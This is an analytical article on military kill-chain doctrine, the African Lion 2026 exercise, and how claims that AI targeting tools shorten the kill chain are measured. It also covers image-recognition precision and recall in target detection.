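# AI Targeting and Autonomous Systems in Military Exercises, and the Shortening of the Kill Chain

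## What a kill chain is and what military exercises are for

African Lion is the largest annual joint exercise held by U.S. Africa Command, the American military headquarters for most of the continent. The 2026 edition ran from April 20 to May 8 in Morocco, Ghana, Senegal and Tunisia. The North Africa Post (2026) reported more than 5,600 civilian and military personnel from over 40 countries. Another article from the outlet, *African Lion 2026 Demonstrates Morocco-U.S. Commitment to Regional Security & Stability* (2026), gives about 5,000 soldiers for Morocco alone. Troops flew small drones and held live-fire drills with autonomous target vehicles. The program also included AI-enabled tools for targeting and for commanding the coalition, according to *US, Royal Moroccan Armed Forces launch African Lion 26 in Morocco*, a story from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

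The organizers wanted those tools to cut the time between detecting a target with a sensor and firing a weapon. That interval is part of the kill chain, the sequence of steps by which a force attacks a target. The American version has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which officers abbreviate to F2T2EA. Two public manuals describe them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains who does what, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lists each step's inputs and outputs.

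### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Most air strikes in a large campaign begin as entries in the air tasking order, a plan that covers 24 hours of operations and takes a staff 72 to 96 hours to prepare. A headquarters is therefore working on about five orders at any time: one that crews have flown and analysts are assessing, one that crews are flying now, and three at different stages of preparation. Deliberate targeting puts targets into these orders. Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late for the day's order and planned targets whose circumstances have changed.

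Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to think that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles. Planners can keep an aircraft on call for a vehicle they expect to move, and a building may become a target only when a particular person walks into it. The steps are the same in substance for both, so the people carrying out a dynamic strike have to answer the same questions as those planning a deliberate one, sometimes within minutes.

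### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher leaves a barn at dawn and stops beside a road. It isn't in any tasking order. If aircraft are to strike it, most of the people who will deal with it are in the combat operations division of the air operations center, the headquarters that runs the air campaign. That division handles the current day's operations.

The search for the launcher began earlier, when intelligence staff studied where launchers might hide and drew up a collection plan to point drones, radar aircraft and other sensors at those places. This morning a drone crew sees a vehicle where there was none an hour ago. The find step yields only a detection that someone judges worth a closer look. Staff can discard the detection, enter the vehicle on the no-strike list, hand it to the deliberate planners if it can wait, or keep watching if they do not know what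 it is. In this case they nominate it as a potential target.

To fix the launcher, staff turn more sensors on it, taking them off other jobs if necessary. The combat operations division can often approve this itself, but sometimes the decision goes to the air component commander, who commands the campaign's air forces. The step produces a location precise enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the launcher will stay vulnerable, and a positive identification. Positive identification is the judgement, from observed characteristics, that the object is what staff think it is. The evidence might be the vehicle's shape on video, its electronic emissions, or the result of an electronic query that friendly equipment answers. A truck carrying pipes can look much like a launcher from above, and staff should catch that kind of mistake at this step.

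Positive identification contributes to a wider process, combat identification, which has up to three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, if known, what its crew intends. The answers can change the launcher's priority. A launcher moving into range of friendly troops, for example, may go to the top of the list.

Sensor operators then track the launcher, which means keeping it in view, recording its movements and revising the estimate of the time left. If it drives under a bridge and several trucks come out on the other side, the staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's scheme, tracking ends only when the effect of the strike is known, so it continues during the next two steps and occupies a sensor throughout. The longer approval takes, the more likely the operators are to lose the launcher.

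In the fourth step, to "target" the launcher here means deciding whether to attack it, with what, and on whose approval. The step begins with target validation, the check that striking the launcher serves the commander's aims and is lawful. Operations staff ask whether destroying it would still contribute to the objectives, whether they have its location right, and how a strike would affect friendly operations nearby. They also check the strike against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how a force may attack. These rules reflect national policy as well as law, so they can forbid a strike that the law would permit. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate, advises on both the law and the rules.

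After validating a target, the same staff check the no-strike list, the list of restricted targets, and the map boundaries that protect their own troops. They look at the weather, enemy air defenses, and which aircraft are close enough with the right munitions and fuel. Specialists match a weapon to the effect the commander wants and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm the strike would probably do to civilians and civilian property. Changing the weapon can require a new estimate. Commanders use the estimate to apply the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The staff then present options, and someone with the authority to approve a strike chooses one and approves it.

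The U.S. Air Force says the target step "can be the lengthiest". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also call it time-consuming, and say that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely mostly on sensors, while targeting and engaging rely on labor and decisions. Software that spots launchers sooner puts them before the same lawyers, weapon specialists and commander sooner, but how soon the strike comes still depends on how fast those people can work.

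Who approves an attack depends on the target and on whether the strike was planned in advance. Engagement authority is the power to order or permit an attack. For a strike in the tasking order, it normally rests with the crew operating the weapon, because the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, has already approved the mission. A strike on the launcher has no such prior approval, so authority over it may start with the joint force commander, who can delegate it to the air component commander. The air component commander can then pass it to the director of the operations center or the chief of the combat operations division. The U.S. Air Force recommends placing engagement authority with whichever command post has the best information. For certain sensitive targets, the authority rests above the joint force commander.

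In the engage step, staff check once more that the launcher is hostile, then issue the order and send it to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The crew may also need clearance from a controller on the ground or in a command aircraft. Combat identification continues until the weapon arrives, in case something changes around the launcher.

Assessment begins with checking whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, using sensors that staff requested during the target step. The first result is rough, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that staffs do not generally recommend another attack based on it, although a commander may authorize one after a confirmed miss. Fuller analysis comes later and covers damage to anything other than the launcher.

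In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone can find and fix the launcher almost at once, then attack it after much briefer coordination. Staff can begin the target checks while others are still confirming the identification. Before any launcher appears, they can also agree on priorities, put aircraft on alert and write down how much risk the commander will accept. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and doctrine recommended it as a way to save time well before the current tools arrived.

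In the same doctrine, the U.S. Air Force warns that a compressed decision leaves less time for coordination, which may lead to friendly fire, harm to non-combatants, breaches of the law of war or the rules of engagement, two units attacking the same target, or aircraft sent with a poorly suited weapon. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the danger of leaving the launcher alone, since it could fire rockets at their own troops.

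### Which manuals are in force

The Joint Chiefs have since replaced the 2018 edition of their publication, so its wording is a guide to the method but no longer the current instruction. The method has lasted, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) still includes an hour on dynamic targeting under the same six names. The Air Force text is probably due for revision too, since it cites the main joint operations manual by a title that the syllabus no longer uses.

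Soldiers at African Lion use a different manual, the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), which organizes the work as decide, detect, deliver and assess, and moves the six steps to an appendix on alternate methods. It replaced a 2015 Army manual that the joint school's reading list still includes. NATO has its own *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), though none of the four host countries belongs to the alliance. The detailed procedures for American forces are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which the four services share but do not release to the public. Outsiders can therefore learn which questions a staff must answer about the launcher, but much less about how the staff answers them under pressure.

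### Training, experiment, demonstration and test

In an exercise, the launcher might be in the desert at Cap Draa, near the Moroccan city of Tan-Tan, where African Lion held its closing event. A soldier drives it, and a staff uses new software that marks launchers in drone video. The software marks this one, and the staff simulates destroying it in time. The conclusions anyone can draw from this depend on what the organizers designed the event to do.

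A training exercise is meant to make people better at their jobs and to see whether they can do them together. Organizers write the scenario and can pause or repeat it when a unit gets stuck. Much of African Lion was training of this kind. *African Lion 2026 academics builds readiness, drives innovation* (Birk, 2026) describes 22 courses on drones, cyber defense and satellite operations, given to more than 400 service members before the simulated combat. A good training exercise is weak evidence that the software works well, because a staff that has to fall back on radios and paper maps when the software performs badly still learns something.

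An experiment is supposed to show whether a new tool or method is worth pursuing. It needs to compare similar staffs hunting similar launchers with and without the software. African Lion's organizers talk about the exercise as an experiment. In the U.S. Army's *New capabilities on horizon for African Lion 2026*, Lt. Col. Nick Dubaz, who heads an innovation cell at the Army command that leads the exercise, said that his team was to identify the best technologies and move them "from experimentation to procurement to fielding as quickly as possible". That is a contest between products, and the winner may still not be good enough to use.

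A vendor demonstration aims only to show that a product can work. The company's engineers may set it up and tune it, and they have good reason to prefer conditions that suit it. Before the exercise, the Army command's Advanced Capabilities Directorate announced that more than 40 technology firms would test their products alongside American forces, according to The North Africa Post's *Defense* (2026). If a firm's software marks the launcher once, the audience learns that it can do so, but not how often it would miss a launcher or mark a truck full of pipes by mistake.

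An independent operational test measures those rates. Ordinary troops use the system in the form they would receive it, under conditions close to combat, and testers who answer to neither the manufacturer nor the office that wants to buy it compare the results with requirements written in advance. In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests for major programs and reports on them to Congress. A test of the launcher would involve many runs with decoys, civilian traffic and jamming, and would count errors as well as hits.

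One event can serve several of these purposes, and press releases tend not to distinguish between them. *US Soldiers test autonomous systems during African Lion 26 in Morocco* (Kamara, 2026) uses the word "test" in its headline but describes useful drone training that built basic proficiency in flying, reconnaissance and combat identification. After the exercise, Lt. Col. Yassine El Semlali, a Moroccan officer who helped direct the field operations, told a television interviewer that the technologies had reduced decision-making time and made targeting more accurate. His remarks appeared in *African Lion 26 showcases high tech future warfare* (2026) in ADF Magazine, which U.S. Africa Command publishes. He may well be right, but an operational test would have to measure how much time the staff saved, in which of the six steps, and compared with what.

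## What shortening the kill chain means and how it is measured

Most official accounts of African Lion claim a shorter kill chain but give no figure. A caption in Kamara's article credits basic drone lessons with "accelerating the sensor-to-shooter kill chain". In Birk's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026), Sgt. Maj. Patrick Jeffrey, of the Army command that led the exercise, says testing the new tools "accelerated decision making and shortened the kill chain". He could have meant that the staff dealt with each target sooner, handled more targets in a day, needed fewer people, or dropped a step or an approval.

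### Four claims in one phrase

Latency is the time one target takes to pass through the chain. Throughput is the number of targets handled in a given time. People confuse the two because a staff that processes each target faster often, though not necessarily, handles more of them.

A hypothetical targeting cell has four people. An analyst spends 10 minutes identifying a launcher. A weapons specialist then spends 20 minutes choosing a munition and estimating the collateral damage. Finally, a commander and a military lawyer review the result together for 10 minutes, and both have to sign. Each launcher takes 40 minutes to process, provided nobody is busy with an earlier one. The cell can process at most three launchers an hour, because the specialist needs 20 minutes for each.

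| Change to the cell | Minutes per launcher | Launchers per hour | People | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Software halves the analyst's work | 35 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| A second weapons specialist joins | 40 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Two cells share one analyst | 40 | 3 | 3½ per cell | 2 |
| The lawyer no longer has to sign | 40 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Faster identification saves five minutes per launcher, but the specialist still finishes only three an hour, so any extra launchers have to wait. A second specialist doubles the output, but each launcher takes as long as before. Two cells can share an analyst because each analyst is busy for only 10 minutes in every 20. This saves a post and changes nothing else, as long as launchers don't turn up in both cells at once. If the lawyer stays to give advice but no longer signs, there is one fewer approval but no time saved, because the commander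 was taking the same 10 minutes anyway.

Which of these matters most depends on the war. Latency determines whether a force catches a launcher that will drive off in 15 minutes. Throughput matters more against a long list of bridges and depots. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a military think tank that advises NATO, criticizes the alliance for setting up its targeting to handle only a small number of targets a day, typically as single strikes.

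Fleeting targets can also be a small part of a campaign. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly et al., 2005) cites an Air Force count from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staffs nominated some 30,000 targets, and crews flew 156 missions against targets the command had marked as time-sensitive and 686 against other dynamic targets. Missions and nominations are different units, so the ratio is rough, but faster dynamic targeting would have changed little for most of the nominated targets.

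### Ways of saving time

The simplest way to shorten the kill chain is to do one step faster. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), Maj. Gen. Daniel Leaf, who then directed the U.S. Air Force's operational requirements, described two training flights in which he had taken part. British Harrier pilots followed spoken directions from one landmark to the next and needed about 10 minutes to find their target. American F-16 pilots received the target's position over a simple data link, and found and attacked it in less than a minute. This was not a controlled experiment, since the crews and aircraft differed, but the data link probably explains the faster time because it replaced a long conversation. The time saved came entirely from the pilots' search, and the comparison did not include how long a staff might take to approve the strike.

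A staff can also run steps in parallel, as doctrine recommends. The U.S. Air Force would ideally give all dynamic targets to one team, so that information doesn't get held up between teams. In the invented cell, a specialist who started on the munition while the analyst was still identifying the launcher would cut the time from 40 minutes to 30. The staff would do no less work, and probably more, because the specialist's effort is wasted whenever the target turns out not to be a launcher.

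Commanders can also settle questions before a target appears. Leaf wanted as much as possible laid out before crews took off, including the process for clearing targets and rules of engagement that told pilots when they could attack. Brig. Gen. David Deptula had such rules when he commanded the patrols over northern Iraq in the late 1990s. After a violation of the no-fly rules, he could choose from Iraqi military targets generally instead of having to strike the radar site responsible. Staff need time to set these criteria in advance, but a measurement that starts at detection does not include that time.

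Delegating the authority to approve strikes has probably saved more time than any machine, at least in coalition wars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes a strike on Taliban troops and tanks gathered on a ridge in Afghanistan. An American forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets, measured their position with a laser range finder and sent the coordinates to the theater command center. A B-52 bomber hit the ridge 19 minutes after the process began. The target was in plain view, in an area where the controller could authorize strikes on certain kinds of targets, including tanks. In the Kosovo war three years earlier, representatives of more than a dozen nations voted on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average.

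The remaining method is to remove a step. In Afghanistan, the U.S. Air Force sent live video from Predator drones straight to AC-130 gunships, instead of first through analysts at an operations center or in the United States as before. The crews studied the area on the way and opened fire without their usual preparatory passes. Any checking the analysts had done now fell to the crews, who had other duties. Arming the Predator itself removed the wait for another aircraft.

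### What one faster part does to the whole

Leaf also pointed out a limit. If the nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away, he said, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. The same holds for any part of the chain that a new tool leaves alone, and computer scientists, who meet the problem when they speed up one part of a program, call the rule Amdahl's law. Suppose the whole chain takes a time T, and a tool makes a share p of it s times faster. The new total is

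T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

where 1 − p is the share that the tool doesn't touch.

In a hypothetical kill chain that takes 120 minutes, staff spend 60 minutes passing data by retyping coordinates, forwarding video and telephoning other headquarters. They spend the other 60 confirming the identification, choosing a weapon and getting the strike approved. If new software makes the data passing 20 times faster, the share of time affected (p) is ½, the speedup (s) is 20, and the new total is 120 × (0.5 + 0.025), or 63 minutes. The vendor can truthfully advertise a twentyfold improvement even though the total falls by slightly less than half. Software that passed the data instantly would reduce the total to 60 minutes.

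To get the total down to three minutes, the staff would also have to cut nearly all of the other hour. Data passing alone still takes three minutes after the improvement. If both halves became 40 times faster, the staff would have a minute and a half to pass the data and another minute and a half for identification, choice of weapon and approval. Receiving the picture sooner does not make people read it 40 times faster. The staff can shorten approval that much only if they do it alongside something else, settle most of it beforehand, hand it to someone closer to the action, or leave some of it out.

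A more innocent possible explanation is that much of the old hour was spent waiting. If approval used to take 25 minutes because the commander was in a meeting for 20 of them, it can fall to five with no loss of care. An outsider who knows only the total times before and after can't tell whether the staff cut the waiting or stopped checking the no-strike list.

Newman and colleagues, who worked for the contractor SRA International, had built a computer model for the U.S. Air Force that separates these cases. They recorded how long a task waited at each desk in the operations center and how long someone worked on it. They ran the chain with and without a new tool and kept everything else the same. They warn of "moving the bottleneck", where a tool does its own job very well but brings no overall gain because the work it speeds up joins a longer queue at the next desk.

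In runs for a 2004 Air Force experiment, a system that let intelligence sensors cue one another improved on the baseline time by 18 to 83 percent, depending on the scenario. The formula would predict roughly this spread if the tool affected a small share of the chain in one scenario and a large share in another. Another tool, which calculated precise coordinates from images, improved the time by 19 to 69 percent and gave a fourfold rise in throughput for the targets it suited, so a seller could quote either figure for the same product.

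I would not lean on the exact percentages, since they are a contractor's predictions.

SRA validated the model largely by briefing its customers and asking for comments, and had not yet added the data it had received from the Iraq war.

### The goal from 1996 to 2000

Much of the U.S. Air Force's interest in speed comes from the failed hunt for Iraq's Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi crews could fire from their trucks and drive away before American and allied pilots could locate them.

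In October 1996, Gen. Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force Chief of Staff, predicted that by about 2025 forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object in the world. The phrase became an unofficial slogan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes how "engage" and "assess" were later added, bringing the number of steps to six. Fogleman's forecast concerned reach and did not specify how many minutes the process should take.

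During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the kill chain sometimes shrank to as little as 12 minutes. Controllers could redirect a U-2 spy plane from another mission to photograph a new area. The aircraft sent its images to Beale Air Force Base in California, where analysts studied them and forwarded the results to the air operations center in Vicenza, Italy. Officers there decided whether to strike and passed the target to aircraft already circling nearby.

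Benjamin Lambeth of RAND, an American research institute, writes in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* that the fast cases were not representative. Drone video typically reached Vicenza in real time, but the staff there struggled to get it to the flying units while it was still useful. The crew of the Joint STARS radar aircraft was too small for the data it had to process, and American officials held back information from allies while they argued about who could see it. Lambeth quotes an intelligence official as saying that "three to four hours is the best we can do" from identifying a target to delivering a weapon. That remark appeared in print two weeks into the war, before the staff had set up a cell for fleeting targets, so it may have been accurate at the time.

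Another RAND study, *Disjointed War*, by Walter Perry and his coauthors, gives response times from tens of minutes to several hours. It attributes the delays to cumbersome control arrangements and to each service sending reconnaissance data up through its own channels. It also describes a delay that better links wouldn't have prevented. The rules of engagement required someone to observe the target to limit civilian harm, and this often cancelled the advantage of rapid data from the Army's artillery-locating radars.

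Gen. John Jumper, who commanded the U.S. Air Force in Europe during the war, took the best cases as his starting point. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told reporters at the time that his forces were trying to get from the first detection image to bombs on target in minutes. In February 2000, by then head of Air Combat Command, he set a goal of "single-digit minutes" from the order to scan an area until bombs hit the target. Two years later, the magazine reported that he thought the kill chain could fall to 10 minutes or less, measured from when a sensor spots the target until a shooter locks on to it. The number of minutes had hardly changed, but the measured interval now started later and ended earlier, which makes the goal easier to reach.

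### Four questions about a time

To interpret a reported kill chain time, a reader needs to know which events started and stopped the clock, what baseline the time was compared with, and how many trials were run.

Timing might start when a sensor first records a launcher, when an analyst notices it, when someone confirms what it is, or when staff nominate it as a target. An hour can pass between the first recording and the nomination. Sensor-to-shooter time, which African Lion's organizers wanted to cut, runs from detection to firing. It excludes the search before detection, the weapon's flight and the assessment afterwards.

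Stopping points vary just as much. In one of their models, Newman and colleagues stopped measuring when someone with authority approved the attack. That makes sense for a study of an operations center, but an aircraft may still have a long way to fly after the approval. Other accounts stop at the order, the shot or the impact.

The most useful baseline is a measurement of the same staff doing the same task without the new tool. A baseline can also come from the record of an earlier war, with other targets and rules, or from an experienced officer's memory. Sources on Kosovo give both 12 minutes and four hours, so someone selling a 10-minute system could choose either figure as the baseline and cite a source for it.

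A single run can mislead, as a sample result from Newman and colleagues shows. They timed the part of the process in which staff handle a nomination, work out how to strike, get approval and send the orders. The shortest run took about 8 minutes, the longest about 29, and the average was close to 20. An observer who saw only the shortest run could have reported that the Air Force had reached single-digit minutes. The count should also include failures, because a staff that loses track of half the launchers it is targeting may still record excellent times for the rest.

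### The three-minute drill in Morocco

African Lion 2026 yielded one figure, for a decision that the joint operations center in Agadir made during one exercise using an AI-driven platform from the software company Palantir. "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026). "We did it in three minutes." A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike on a mock battlefield hundreds of miles from the center.

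If both numbers are right, the decision became 40 to 60 times faster. This is plausible because artillery within range avoids Leaf's problem of the distant aircraft, and the staff had worked on moving data. In Birk's *'MC Hammer' radio delivers tactical edge that is too legit to quit* (2026), Leonguerrero explains that the command had no single route for bringing outside companies' data, such as locations and video, into its own systems until a new radio and cloud network provided one. His team also fed video from Moroccan drones into the network and, after six days of development, got live video into the command software. These changes could well have greatly shortened two or three hours of telephoning and retyping.

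CBS News doesn't report when the three minutes began. In its own explanation of the term, the kill chain runs from the identification of a target to the pull of a trigger, but Leonguerrero was speaking of a decision. The three minutes may have started when a drone found the target, or when a confirmed target appeared on a screen in Agadir with its coordinates. In the second case, they exclude the find and fix steps and perhaps most of the identification.

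It is also unclear whether the three minutes end with the commander's approval, the order, the first shell leaving the gun or its impact. They almost certainly exclude assessment.

The baseline was Leonguerrero's own estimate. He said that the task "might have taken" two or three hours, which suggests he hadn't measured it. He is well placed to judge, since he was the exercise's chief of fires, the officer responsible for artillery and other strikes, as well as its chief of future operations. But he was also project manager of the innovation division that brought in the new tools, so he was partly reporting on his own project. Radios, drones, training and procedures may also have improved over the five years, yet a comparison between then and now attributes the whole difference to the software.

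He described a single decision. Neither CBS News nor the Army's accounts give details of how often the staff tried the drill, how long the slowest attempt took, how many targets they lost, rejected or got wrong, or what they knew beforehand. If the planners had already agreed that any vehicle of a certain type in a certain part of the range was a valid target, and had a battery loaded and waiting, three minutes would be a fair result for a rehearsed procedure, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the staff could handle a vehicle nobody expected. The times the Army has published from two of its other exercises, Project Convergence and Scarlet Dragon, are worth checking for the same gaps. It is also an open question whether any of these gains would carry over to a war.

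Before African Lion took place, the U.S. Army announced in a preview that the headquarters was "fundamentally shortening the kill chain." The evaluation described in the preview consisted of digital surveys in which soldiers rated the equipment's performance. The results went into a scorecard for each vendor, to inform development and purchasing. Such surveys are good for identifying problems like an overheating radio or a confusing menu, but they don't measure how long the kill chain takes. The Army Test and Evaluation Command took part and may have kept better records, but the published accounts include none.

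Timing a staff at work is not difficult. In 2005, Newman and colleagues were already building a tool that replayed records from the Air Force's coordination software after an exercise, desk by desk and with a clock, to show where each decision had been delayed. They demonstrated a prototype that March at Joint Red Flag, another American exercise.

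## How AI helps to identify targets

Nobody outside the command can tell whether the three-minute drill in Agadir included identifying the target. Identification is part of the find and fix steps, and it is slow because most drone footage shows empty ground. A soldier may watch a road for hours before a vehicle appears. Software can continuously search many video feeds at once, so image recognition should save a lot of time. The actual saving depends on how many vehicles it misses and how many false alerts people have to dismiss.

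### From detection to a lawful target

Suppose a drone's camera passes over the rocket launcher parked beside the road. Detecting it means noticing an object in the picture. Classifying it means saying what type of object it is, such as a truck or, more precisely, a truck carrying a certain model of rocket launcher. Identifying it as hostile means establishing that it belongs to the enemy. Staff validate it later, in the target step, when they consider the commander's aims and the law.

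Image recognition detects and classifies possible targets. It can also help identify which side equipment belongs to when the enemy's looks distinctive, but opposing armies often use the same models and capture each other's vehicles. If both sides have the same launcher, staff need other evidence to tell whose it is, such as the reported positions of friendly units, the launcher's radio traffic, or a recording of where it came from. Validating a target depends on the rules of engagement and the commander's priorities, which aren't in the image, and on whether civilians are nearby, which the image may not show.

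Officers and journalists often use "identify" for all of this, which makes the software sound more capable than it is. An early example comes from Forging Sabre, an exercise that Singapore's armed forces held in Idaho in October 2019, where they first tried a program named Automatic Target Detection. A Heron 1 drone sent live video of three moving vehicles to a command post, and red rectangles appeared around them on the screen. *Exercise Forging Sabre*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes the rectangles as confirmation that the vehicles were threats. But Col. Aldrin Tan, who headed the command post, told CNA that commanders still decided whether a target was an enemy.

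Before they had the program, his staff had to know what a typical enemy truck looked like and pick it out of video that might also show civilian trucks. The developers gave the program intelligence on what enemy vehicles looked like so that it could identify them. This works as long as enemy vehicles look distinctive, which exercise organizers can arrange. A second program at Forging Sabre estimated when the vehicles would reach a suitable place for a strike, accounting for the roads and the weapon's blast radius. Tan said the staff had struggled to make this estimate by hand. The officers reported faster and easier decisions, but CNA gives no count of vehicles missed or wrongly marked.

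### From labeled images to an alert

The software that draws these boxes is now usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers start by collecting images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labeled it with a class, such as "tank" or "truck". A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began applying AI to drone video in 2017.

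In training, the network predicts boxes and classes for a batch of images, and a formula measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The computer then changes the network's adjustable values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers keep some labeled images out of training and use them to test the network.

The trained network takes in video frames and produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 for "tank" can be read as an 80 percent chance that the object is a tank only if developers have checked that scores match real frequencies for known objects in similar pictures. A network can also give a high score to something unlike anything in its training set.

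Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the screen shows an alert. With a low threshold, staff see nearly every tank along with many things that aren't tanks. Raising the threshold removes false alerts, but also the alerts for some real tanks.

In November 2025, the U.S. Army's 4th Infantry Division used this method at the second of its Ivy Sting exercises, which test new command software. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, told reporters that his people had spent a week training models to recognize the old vehicles used as targets on the firing range (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to COTS Journal, which credits the software to the company Striveworks, a Ghost-X drone streamed live video during the exercise while the models looked for Soviet-designed T-72 tanks. Retraining a model in a week is valuable in a war where vehicles change their appearance. But finding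 the same wrecks on the same range is an easy test, because the model may have learned to spot rust or the cleared ground around a wreck rather than the vehicle itself.

Armies also combine video with other sensors. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs, so the network needs separate training on them. Receivers can detect a vehicle's radio or radar only while it is transmitting, and can then estimate the transmitter's type and location. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) quotes a general who credits video and radar algorithms with finding targets at Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. By May 2026, that system was receiving more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson in GZERO Media (2026).

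To combine feeds, software first has to work out which reports concern the same object, usually by comparing positions and times. If a camera shows a truck and a receiver places a military radar within a few meters of it at the same moment, the software can merge the two reports and score the truck as a more likely target. If the radar signal came from a launcher behind the next building, the match is wrong, and the software has raised a civilian truck's score by adding the launcher's emissions to its record.

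### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of real targets that produce an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are right. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that produce an alert, and people easily mistake it for the share of alerts that are wrong.

A hypothetical search area contains 10,000 objects, 100 of which are military vehicles. The software detects 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects.

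| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alerts are right, a precision of about 31 percent. Both of the software's rates sound good, and still more than two alerts in three are wrong, because the other objects outnumber the military vehicles by 99 to 1. In general,

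precision = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

where r is the recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the share of objects that are military vehicles. With 10 military vehicles among the 10,000 objects, the precision of the same software falls to about 4 percent. With 1,000 it rises to 83 percent. A firing range full of old tanks therefore flatters a detector, compared with a province where a few launchers hide among ordinary traffic.

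Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the software handles correctly, is a poor guide in such cases. The software in the table gets 9,792 objects right, or 97.9 percent, while a program that never produced an alert would get 99 percent.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent and recall to 60 percent, there would be about 80 alerts, 60 of them correct. Precision would more than double, to about 75 percent, but the staff would miss 40 vehicles instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a missed launcher can do and what happens to a wrongly marked truck.

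A second sensor can help more if its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's. Suppose a radar has the same two rates as the camera, and staff see an alert only when both sensors mark an object. About 81 military vehicles and 4 other objects would pass, giving a precision of 95 percent. If an alert from either sensor were enough, staff would see 99 of the 100 vehicles and about 392 false alerts. But sensors often make the same mistakes. Both can mark a metal decoy of the right shape as a military vehicle, in which case the second sensor only makes staff more confident in the error.

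The 90 correct alerts classify vehicles correctly, but some of those vehicles may be friendly, abandoned or parked beside a hospital. People have to sort these out along with the 198 false alerts. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

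### Snow, decoys and ordinary trucks

A recall of 90 percent holds only in conditions like those of the test. At Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm still worked but performed worse when the weather changed, and they got the developers to improve it for different kinds of weather, Probasco writes. In Ukraine, American algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Snow covers the edges and colors that distinguish a tank from its surroundings, and a tank without a turret lacks the part that most distinguishes it from other tracked vehicles. A person who knows how a tank is built can allow for the damage, but a network may never have been trained on a labeled picture of a tank damaged this way.

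In 2021 and 2022, Maven's staff narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. They probably rejected some for reasons other than accuracy.

New terrain can change both rates. Desert scrub has few objects that resemble a truck, while a port has thousands of containers, cranes and trailers. If moving from desert to port raised the false alarm rate in the invented example from 2 to 6 percent, the software would produce 594 false alerts and its precision would fall to 13 percent, even if it still found 90 of the 100 vehicles.

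Camouflage and distance give the software less of a vehicle to analyze, so the Singaporean program could miss a truck that was too far away or well hidden. Tan replied that the enemy would then have to camouflage every vehicle, which takes effort. He has a point, since an army that spends time hiding its vehicles has less time to fire rockets. Better cameras are another response. The U.S. Army's C5ISR Center, a laboratory for sensors and communications, is working on a compact telescope that would give recognition software on drones sharper images at long range, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics*.

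Decoys are meant to cause false alerts. At the first Scarlet Dragon, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank standing in the open at the corps's base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This was a success for the exercise, because the inflatable stood in for a real tank, but in a war the same result could waste a missile. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test at the same base in the summer of 2020 in which the target was a real, decommissioned tank. Soldiers checked and confirmed the program's choice before a message went to a rocket launcher. People reviewing a satellite image can catch a crude decoy, but good decoys deceive people too.

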